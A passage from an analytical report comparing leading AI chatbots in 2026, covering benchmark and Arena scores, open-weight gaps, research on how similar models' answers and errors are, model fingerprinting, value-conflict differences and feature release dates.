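exactly the share that a 25-point lead predicts. On the hard requests alone, the gap would be about 315 points. A voter who asks for a birthday poem would never see it, and a physicist might see it every day.

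The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar pattern within one company's range. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's strongest public model is no better than its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks.

Voters also respond to things other than quality. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who list the order, length and style of the two answers as possible biases. The March scores include Arena's correction for length and formatting, which should remove some of this bias. Speed may also affect votes. O’Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, reports another blogger's analysis of Agent Duel, a different site with blind votes. Speed influenced votes there nearly as much as capability did, largely because people often voted before the answers had finished.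 This evidence is second-hand and covers only one site, and Arena's voters may be more patient.

Companies can also influence the scores. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer may test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. If a company tested ten equally good versions, and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would on average be 15 points too high, most of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for the leaderboard, though Meta disputed some of the criticism. Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena-style conversations improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. The top scores may therefore be close partly because several companies have tuned their models to the same voters' preferences.

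Ordinary benchmarks have a different problem, saturation. When a test is too easy, every good model scores near the maximum and the differences disappear. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1 percentage point apart on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers to each question instead of four, they were 9 points apart. By early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91% on MMLU-Pro. Stanford HAI treats this as further evidence of convergence at the frontier. It may equally mean that MMLU-Pro needs replacing, as MMLU did.

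### Harder tests

All the companies that Stanford HAI lists at the top have released newer models since March. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and sells the data, tracks them with its Intelligence Index, which averages results on difficult tests. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the index uses questions or answers that the public cannot see, so developers cannot easily train on them.

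The index has changed version several times, and each change raised or lowered all the scores. Readers can therefore compare the three leading developers' scores within a row of this table but not between versions.

| Date (2026) | Version | First | Second | Third | First minus third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | OpenAI 50 | Anthropic 49 | Google 48 | 2 |
| September | 4.3 | Anthropic 53 | OpenAI 53 (tied) | Meta 48 | 5 |
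| 27 October | 5 | Anthropic 58 | OpenAI 57 | Google 50 | 8 |
| 28 October | 5 | Google 59 | Anthropic 58 | OpenAI 57 | 2 |
| 18 November | 5 | Anthropic 65 | OpenAI 62 | Google 61 | 4 |

In January the results matched Arena's, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described a three-way tie. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points above any other company's best model. By September, according to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic, Meta was third, and Google had no model in the top six. Google took first place within weeks, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported one day after version 5 came out.

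Anthropic and OpenAI released models in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (max) scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of 74 models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, 5 points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth release in seven weeks, scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A single point means little here, since Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 each rose by one point between late October and mid-November without a new release.

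### Three leaders and a gap

The other companies are well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and its much cheaper Muse Ember at 36. Comparing Muse Wonder with Claude Fable 5.2 is a little unfair, because Meta has a stronger model, Muse Wonder Full. But Muse Wonder Full can have scored at most 50. Artificial Analysis had tested it by 27 October, when Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. The same limit applies to any other model tested by then from outside these three companies. The leaders have since reached scores between 61 and 65.

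Three developers score within 4 points of each other, and the third is roughly 11 points or more ahead of the rest. This leading group is smaller than Arena's results suggested in March. It is impossible to tell whether xAI has dropped out of the group since then or was never as close on difficult work, because both the tests and the models have changed.

The gap would matter more if the leading group were stable, but Google was behind Meta in September and had the top model by the end of October. A company now at 50 could plausibly do the same, although Google had far more computing power and money than most companies.

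Gaps on hard tests also call for some caution, because a test can exaggerate differences as well as hide them. CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, is the closest thing in the index to a test of advanced mathematics. For version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models would have solved all 30 dropped questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 6. The smaller gap is more relevant to most people, and the larger one to a physicist who uses a model only for problems that other models can't solve.

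### Equal totals, different strengths

Two models with the same index score can be quite different to use. Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 are both small, cheap models that score 36.

| Test | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 36 | 36 |
| Tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| Code that a project's maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | 27.2% | 34.9% |
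| Factual questions answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 21.1% | 34.7% |
| Tendency to guess when it does not know | 17.4% | about 35% |

Muse Ember refuses to answer 64% of the factual questions, so it gets few right but seldom makes something up. Haiku answers more and makes up more. A student looking for quick explanations might prefer Haiku, while a company that has to check every statement might prefer Ember, so an average of the rows would not help either of them choose.

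The strongest models also have different strengths. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September, but Claude was better at a long office assignment (AA-Briefcase) and at scientific programming, while Astra was better at command-line work and at automating tasks across business software. When version 5 appeared, six models from five companies each led at least one of its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led three and GPT-6 Astra two. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was best at answering questions about long professional documents, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was best at command-line work, although both were well behind in the overall ranking.

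Gemini 4 Carbon is perhaps the clearest case. It ranked first overall on 28 October and led four of the nine tests, but on the office assignment it scored 1,609, behind xAI's Grok 4.7 (1,638), Meta's Muse Wonder (1,659) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,678). Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, scored 1,812. If these scores follow the same formula as Arena's, Sonnet's work would beat Carbon's in about 76% of direct comparisons. Overall rank that week was a poor guide for a lawyer or consultant choosing a chatbot.

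Results are mixed even within a single subject such as coding. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, and three other models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 42%. On a separate index of coding agents, which tests a model together with the company's own coding tool, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The leading coding products look nearly interchangeable on that index, although Fable is 4 points ahead of Neon on the general index.

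GDPx, a rival test from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, ranks the companies differently again. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering, and describes Gemini 4 Neon as much improved but overrated. Each field has fewer than 20 tasks on average, so if a model passes half of them, chance could easily move its score in that field by 10 points. The overall ranking is therefore more reliable than the result for a single field.

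A test's scoring method also affects how close the models look. One test in the September index has 657 office workflows, such as updating records across several programs. With partial credit for each objective, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, just ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. When only workflows completed in full without breaking a rule counted, Astra scored 41.6%, against 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5. The second set of figures is more relevant to someone who wants to delegate a job without checking the result.

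### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models almost caught up with closed ones on Arena and then fell back. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, enough to win 73% of comparisons. The lead had shrunk to 7 points by August 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was the strongest open model. In March 2026 the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best open one, GLM-5, by 49 points, enough to win 57% of comparisons.

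The harder index shows a larger gap between open-weight models and the leader. In version 5 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader, compared with a gap of 3 points in version 4.3. The 12-point figure understates the gap for models that people could download, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights when Artificial Analysis tested it. Among the models that were available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Anthropic's small Haiku model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

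Most of the change from 3 points to 12 came from the choice of tests. One possible explanation is that open-weight developers had trained, deliberately or not, on material resembling the old public questions, which would not have helped on the new private ones. Kimi's results partly fit this. It led Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public, with 67%, but scored at most 28% on the private FrontierCode 2.0. However, it also beat Google's best model on the office assignment, which is private. A simpler explanation is that open-weight models are particularly weak at the long scientific tasks that version 5 added. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of those, Kimi 34% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most other open-weight models completed less than 10%.

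These figures also help explain why much cheaper open-weight models have not taken over the API market. Easy tests probably made them look closer to closed models than they were. For a customer whose work resembles the scientific tasks, a model that succeeds 13% of the time is a poor substitute for one that succeeds 63% of the time, however cheap it is.

A gap in points does not convert easily into a lag in months. Goldstein and Salib put rivals' general lag at about half a year. If progress at the frontier speeds up while that lag stays the same, the gap in points grows. The top score on version 5 rose by 7 points within about three weeks of its launch, so faster progress may explain some of the widening.

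### What public models can show

All of these comparisons use models as a tester can buy them, usually at the most expensive setting. Developers let customers choose how much a model "thinks" before answering, and this setting affects scores more than the choice of company. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, where each task cost about a tenth as much. That 23-point difference is more than five times the gap between Anthropic's and Google's best models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in the index. Few people planning a holiday with a chatbot get anything like that effort, and a company with a quick default setting may be selling subscribers a much weaker product than its top score suggests. No published ranking measures what an ordinary user of each chatbot gets.

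Availability can be a problem as well. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, Google was offering it only to selected users.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have private models far more powerful than their public ones, Axios reported in November 2026. Some of this difference is deliberate. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic added guardrails that pass requests it considers risky to an older, weaker model. The guardrails did this in about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions, so the June score of 64.9 was for a mixture of two models.

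The public versions are the right ones to compare when choosing a chatbot, because nobody can subscribe to the others, but they are much weaker evidence of what the laboratories can do. If a leading company withholds its best models while a rival releases everything, the two will look closer than they are, and the March cluster on Arena could have formed that way. Two companies with equally strong private models may also look unequal because one released its latest a month earlier. Google alone released four models in seven weeks of autumn 2026, so any ranking compares companies at different points in their release schedules. If OpenAI and Anthropic both have far stronger private models and Google does not, Google's 61 would overstate how close it is to them.

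## Do different chatbots give the same answers?

Two equally capable models can still give very different answers when a request has many good ones, such as a wedding toast or a name for a bakery. Since 2025, several research groups have compared how dozens of models answer such requests. Most found that the models' answers resemble one another more than people's answers do. They disagree about how much more, mainly because they measure similarity in different ways and compare it with different things.

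### How to measure the similarity of two texts

Counting shared words is the simplest method, but it would miss the resemblance between "Time is a river" and "The hours flow past us like a stream". Most researchers therefore use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers or more. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. If each list gives the coordinates of an arrow, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

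$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of arrow $a$. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose that an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a sentence concerns time, water and food. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such labels.)

| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity to "Time is a river" |
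|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | (4, 3, 0) | 1 |
| The hours flow past us like a stream | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 |
| Time is a thief | (4, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Butter the toast | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

For the second row, the calculation is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25. The thief and the river are different ideas, but they still score 0.80 because both sentences are about time. Any two answers to the same question share a topic, so they will look fairly similar even if they have nothing else in common.

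### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known result comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail, using 100 open-ended questions adapted from real conversations with GPT-4. Each model answered every question 50 times, at settings that allow a fair amount of randomness. The average cosine similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

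When Jiang and colleagues asked models to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models also gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, but both were Qwen models, so the match isn't evidence that rival companies' models give the same answers.

In the most quoted example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

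They also tried a measure that does not depend on a similarity threshold. For each question, they took the 50 answers most similar to each other and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models.

### How similar would different ideas look?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found several weaker than they looked. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, again 50 times each, and used Claude Fable 5 to record what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

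A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The next most common comparisons were to a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), with rarer ones including a glacier and a candle. The shares add up to more than 100% because some models, mostly the same five, offered several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers did not form a second cluster around another metaphor.

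Even with this correction, the answers vary little, since one idea appears in 80% to 90% of them, which is at least as uniform as two clusters would be. Schaeffer and colleagues think the rarer answers still matter because they show that the models can produce other metaphors without retraining. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which included love, food and the internet. Averaged over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for about 39% of the answers.

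Their second objection is that almost any two sensible answers to one question would look similar when compared with answers to unrelated questions. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen levels, for example, share no topic, vocabulary or format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as the river and the thief. They sorted the answers into ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a model read the texts. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues often used to show how repetitive the answers were.

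Part of the effect remains. In the original data, 61.2% of same-question pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas, depending on the method. But Jiang and colleagues calculated the 61.2% from pairs of answers by the same model. The ratio is good evidence that a chatbot repeats itself when someone asks it the same thing twice, but much weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT and Gemini agree.

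For different models, the averages are a better guide. A pair of models at 0.82 is well above the level expected for two different ideas, while a pair at 0.71 is about at that level. The comparison is approximate because Schaeffer and colleagues used half of the questions and a different selection of models, but it suggests that some rival models produce the same ideas and that others mostly share a topic.

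The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 groups of people. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, about 22 models would appear, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

The wording of a request also affects the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that the researchers could assign to one idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers could not be classified. A user who asks for something unusual will probably get a less predictable answer, but it may not be a better one.

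The most serious gap Schaeffer and colleagues identified was the lack of a human comparison. They tried to collect answers from online workers but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Human writers might well give similar answers too, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

### Are people more varied?

Other studies do include a human comparison. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used 390 questions in 13 languages that at least three volunteers had already answered in writing. They collected 50 answers to each question from each of 23 open-weight models. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model.

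Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than two people's. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than models' answers.

By these figures, the variety in answers from two different models is about halfway between that of one model's repeated answers and that of a group of people. The real gap between models and people may be smaller, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and length can affect similarity. When Davey and colleagues cut the answers to equal length, the gap between one model's repeated answers and people's answers hardly changed, but they did not repeat this check for different models.

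In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) avoided much of the length problem by using psychologists' creativity tests, which ask for short answers in a set format. They compared 102 people with seven models from 2024, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. In one test, participants listed creative uses for a common object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In the second, they started from a word and kept writing down the next word that came to mind. In the third, they named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

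Individually, the models did about as well as the people. On the test of creative uses, the average originality score was 0.711 for models and 0.696 for people. But the models' lists were much more alike than the people's. The table shows average similarities, with Wenger and Kenett's figures converted from distances. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the tasks and embedding models differ between rows.

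| Task | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions in 13 languages (Davey and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Creative uses for an object (Wenger and Kenett) | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| The same, one-word uses only | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Keeping only one-word uses removes any similarity in phrasing and halves the gap between models and people, from 0.28 to 0.14. Phrasing may therefore account for more of the gap than Wenger and Kenett suggest, though this restriction also excludes more elaborate ideas. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising them $200 for the best score closed about two-fifths of the gap.

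Five Llama models, all made by Meta, were barely more alike than models from different companies. If that holds generally, switching to another company's model gives a user little more variety than switching between models from the same company.

People's answers also vary more than chatbots' do on questions of judgment. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat or how long a police traffic stop should take. Courts often decide such cases by asking what is reasonable, which has no fixed answer. About half of the people estimated a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one, while the models estimated only the reasonable amount, 20 times each.

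The models' answers generally followed people's but varied less. On some questions the models gave nearly the same figure every time, as if the law set a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers from both groups before comparing them, which probably narrowed the human range more than the models', so the real difference may be larger. The models also leaned towards answers that favour the government and companies, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues regard these last findings as suggestive and call for more systematic research.

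### Oak, rose, hammer

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, compared one-word answers directly instead of using embeddings. He asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to answer 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", in one word, and repeated each request eight times. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, ignoring plurals and variant spellings, so the method needs no similarity threshold.

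Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. One answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and in the median category the leading answer had 58%. The least uniform category was virtue, where honesty led with 23%. When Parikh asked the models to pick any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

A person asked to name a tree might well say oak too, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with existing records of the examples people give. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. Word frequency did not explain the concentration either. The leading answer had an average share of 63%, but would have had 12% if the models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text.

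The 87 models from major developers were at least as uniform as the whole group, so small or obscure models did not cause the pattern. Even models that avoided the most common answer tended to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup were mustard.

The one-word instruction might have pushed the models towards the obvious choice, so Parikh repeated the requests without it. Oak stayed at 95%, but a few answers changed. For example, the most common painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh when the models could write a sentence. People rarely make requests like these, and the census does not show that longer answers are equally uniform, but it does show that much of the sameness is real and not a product of embeddings.

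The models were not equally predictable. Parikh gave each one a score based on how surprising its answers were, given everyone else's. If a model gives an answer that has a share $p$ of the other models' answers, its surprisal is

$$s = -\log_2 p,$$

measured in bits. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. (Parikh adjusts the shares slightly so that an answer nobody else gave does not score infinity.) Averaged over all the categories, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Models from leading US developers averaged 1.54 and Chinese ones 1.59, so neither group was more original.

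Predictability also varied within a single company. Claude Fable 5 gave gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, while most other models gave cheddar and apple. It scored 1.76, against 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same period. The order later reversed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1. A user who prefers a model for its unusual suggestions cannot count on the next version to be as unusual.

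### Wrong answers in common

When two models agree on a question with one right answer, it is usually because both got it right, so testing whether they are alike requires looking at the questions they get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, had results for 349 models on 12,032 questions.

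One study looked at the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. On Helm, every question has three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The models matched about 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random wrong answers would match 12.7% of the time, and the models matched 42.3% of the time.

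The two results are closer than they look. The highest possible match is 100%, so one can express the excess over chance as a share of the room above it:

$$\frac{0.60-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.423-0.127}{1-0.127}\approx 0.34.$$

On both leaderboards, then, models matched about as often as if they had picked the same wrong option on 34% to 40% of such questions and guessed on the rest.

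Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to make the same errors. The table gives the change in percentage points associated with each factor, compared with a typical pair of models from different companies with average accuracy. When both models in that typical pair are wrong, they give the same answer 60.2% of the time on Helm and 39.8% on Hugging Face.

| Change | Helm | Hugging Face |
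|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +13.5 | +5.0 |

On Helm, accuracy had six times as much effect as sharing a company on whether two models gave the same wrong answer. A model one standard deviation above average is more accurate than roughly five in six of the models. Two strong models from rival companies would give the same wrong answer on nearly 74% of the questions they both missed, while two average models from one company would do so on about 62%.

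The link between accuracy and shared errors matters for the leading chatbots because they are the most accurate. But the chance rate assumes that a model that does not know the answer is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Exam writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, and students would also cluster on the tempting ones. Some answer keys also contain mistakes. A strong model that gets such a question right is marked wrong, and it matches every other strong model that got it right. Because strong models make few real mistakes, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. That could explain part of the link with accuracy, and a comparison with people would help here as much as it did for metaphors.

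Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. This task has no answer key, so they counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This overstates how similar the models are, because any quirk in a human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction.

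Some of the strongest matches probably occur because one model derives from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. If one does derive from the other, they are not independent products.

These reservations don't remove the problem with using one chatbot to check another. If both are wrong, there is a good chance they will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

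### Similar content in different words

The embedding scores in the hivemind debate reduce the similarity of two whole answers to one number. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well that number matches what readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form (how the answers were written and laid out). Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the two answers sentence by sentence. Its correlation with the ratings for form was only 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. One pair had an embedding score of 0.85, but the readers rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

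Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, length, emotional tone and the use of lists. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}},$$

where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between two models' answers to the same question, $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between two answers by one model, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers picked at random. When $N$ is 1, switching models makes no more difference than asking the same model again. When it is 0, two models' answers to one question differ as much as answers to unrelated questions.

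For embeddings, the distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so $N$ was 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91, the highest of all 25 measures. $N$ was 0.80 for sentence-by-sentence content and 0.34 for one measure of shared wording. The lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.10, were for how answers begin and end. Qiu and colleagues concluded that models say similar things in different words.

They also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. Whether the models grew more alike depends on the measure.

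| Measure | Change in the difference between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer embeddings | −10.0% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | +9.6% |
| Length of answers | +31.5% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| How answers end | +169.0% |

The models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 measures where the difference between them changed significantly. Each model also became more repetitive on most measures. However, the models grew more alike on the embedding score, the figure people usually cite for convergence.

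The increases matter a little less than their number suggests. The largest were in sign-offs and vocabulary, which matter less to most users than the advice in the middle, and readers' ratings of form barely depended on them. Differences in content grew by less than 10%. The models were also mostly small, because Qiu and colleagues needed at least 30 usable answers per question from each one and the largest models would have cost too much. The leading chatbots may have changed differently.

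### Telling the models apart

Different models' answers are distinct enough that it is fairly easy to tell which model wrote one. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple program that uses only the words and phrases in an answer to identify which of five chat models wrote it. The program was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A more elaborate classifier reached 95.1%, even with formatting symbols removed. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" or "below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the user's material with phrases such as "according to the text".

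Models themselves have since become good at this task. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They showed other models a single text and asked who had written it, giving them no web access or list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. According to the explanations the researchers collected, Gemini's writing was recognisable by its clichés and invented quotations.

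For the other eight developers, the models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually took Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues mention one possible reason, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. Another possibility is that a model with no list of candidates names the famous companies first. That would produce similar errors, but it would not explain why Kimi in particular looks like Claude.

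Even one-word answers can identify a model. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method for recognising any of 94 models from their answers to requests of the same form as Parikh's. The method counts how often each model gives each answer, then finds which model would be most likely to produce a new set of answers. If one model says gouda in 90% of attempts and another in 5%, a single "gouda" makes the first model 18 times as likely to be the source, and a second, equally telling answer makes it 324 times as likely. A few such differences are enough to tell two models apart, even if they agree on oak, rose and hammer.

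The evidence that chatbots give similar answers is compatible with the evidence that each has a recognisable style, because a model can be identified from very small differences if they are consistent. Two doctors with distinctive handwriting may still prescribe the same pill. Being able to tell the leading chatbots apart therefore shows that they are not identical, but it does not show that a user who switches between them will get different advice.

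### Differences in character

Comparing what models do when two good aims conflict gives more useful evidence. Developers write specifications for how a model should behave, and these often include several values it should respect at once. When a user asks for blunt feedback on a grieving friend's poem, for example, honesty conflicts with kindness, and the specification may not state which should take priority.

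*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve frontier models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. The values the models put first differed systematically by model family, although their developers train them for similar purposes. These differences can change what a chatbot tells a user to do.

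In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, responses also broke a specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios. The researchers traced this to contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. Some of the variety between chatbots may therefore come from how each developer's training happened to resolve these problems, and a developer that tightened its specification could remove that variety unintentionally.

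The scenarios were built to provoke disagreement, so they cannot show how often an ordinary user would notice it. A request for a packing list will rarely involve a conflict of values, but someone who asks whether to report a colleague, or how frankly to answer a difficult relative, might get noticeably different advice from Claude than from ChatGPT. An average similarity score cannot be used to identify the questions where that difference matters.

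## Do the products offer the same features on the same terms?

Features are easier to compare than answers because companies publish dated announcements of new ones. Most dates in this table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Google's *Release Notes* for Gemini and Anthropic's *Release notes* for Claude. Each date is the month a feature first reached some customers, often only paying ones in the United States, so most users got it later. "By" means the feature existed in that month and may be older.

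| Feature | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | October 2024 | by March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Deep research | February 2025 | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Editing canvas | by October 2024 | March 2025 | by December 2024 |
| Spoken conversation | by October 2024 | September 2024 | by August 2025 |
| Connections to other apps | March 2023 | September 2023 | by November 2024 |
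| Office agent that uses files on the user's computer | July 2026 | June 2026 | January 2026 |

In deep research, the chatbot searches the web for minutes at a time and then writes a report with sources. A canvas is a panel beside the chat where the user and the chatbot edit a document or a program together.

A few of the dates come from other sources. Verdict's *OpenAI integrates web search into ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI planned to extend search, launched in October 2024, to ChatGPT's voice mode and canvas, so both existed by then. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Recent Claude Updates Favor Practical Reliability Over Novelty* covered Claude's voice mode in August 2025. Older entries in Anthropic's *Release Notes* date Claude's link to Google Docs to November 2024.

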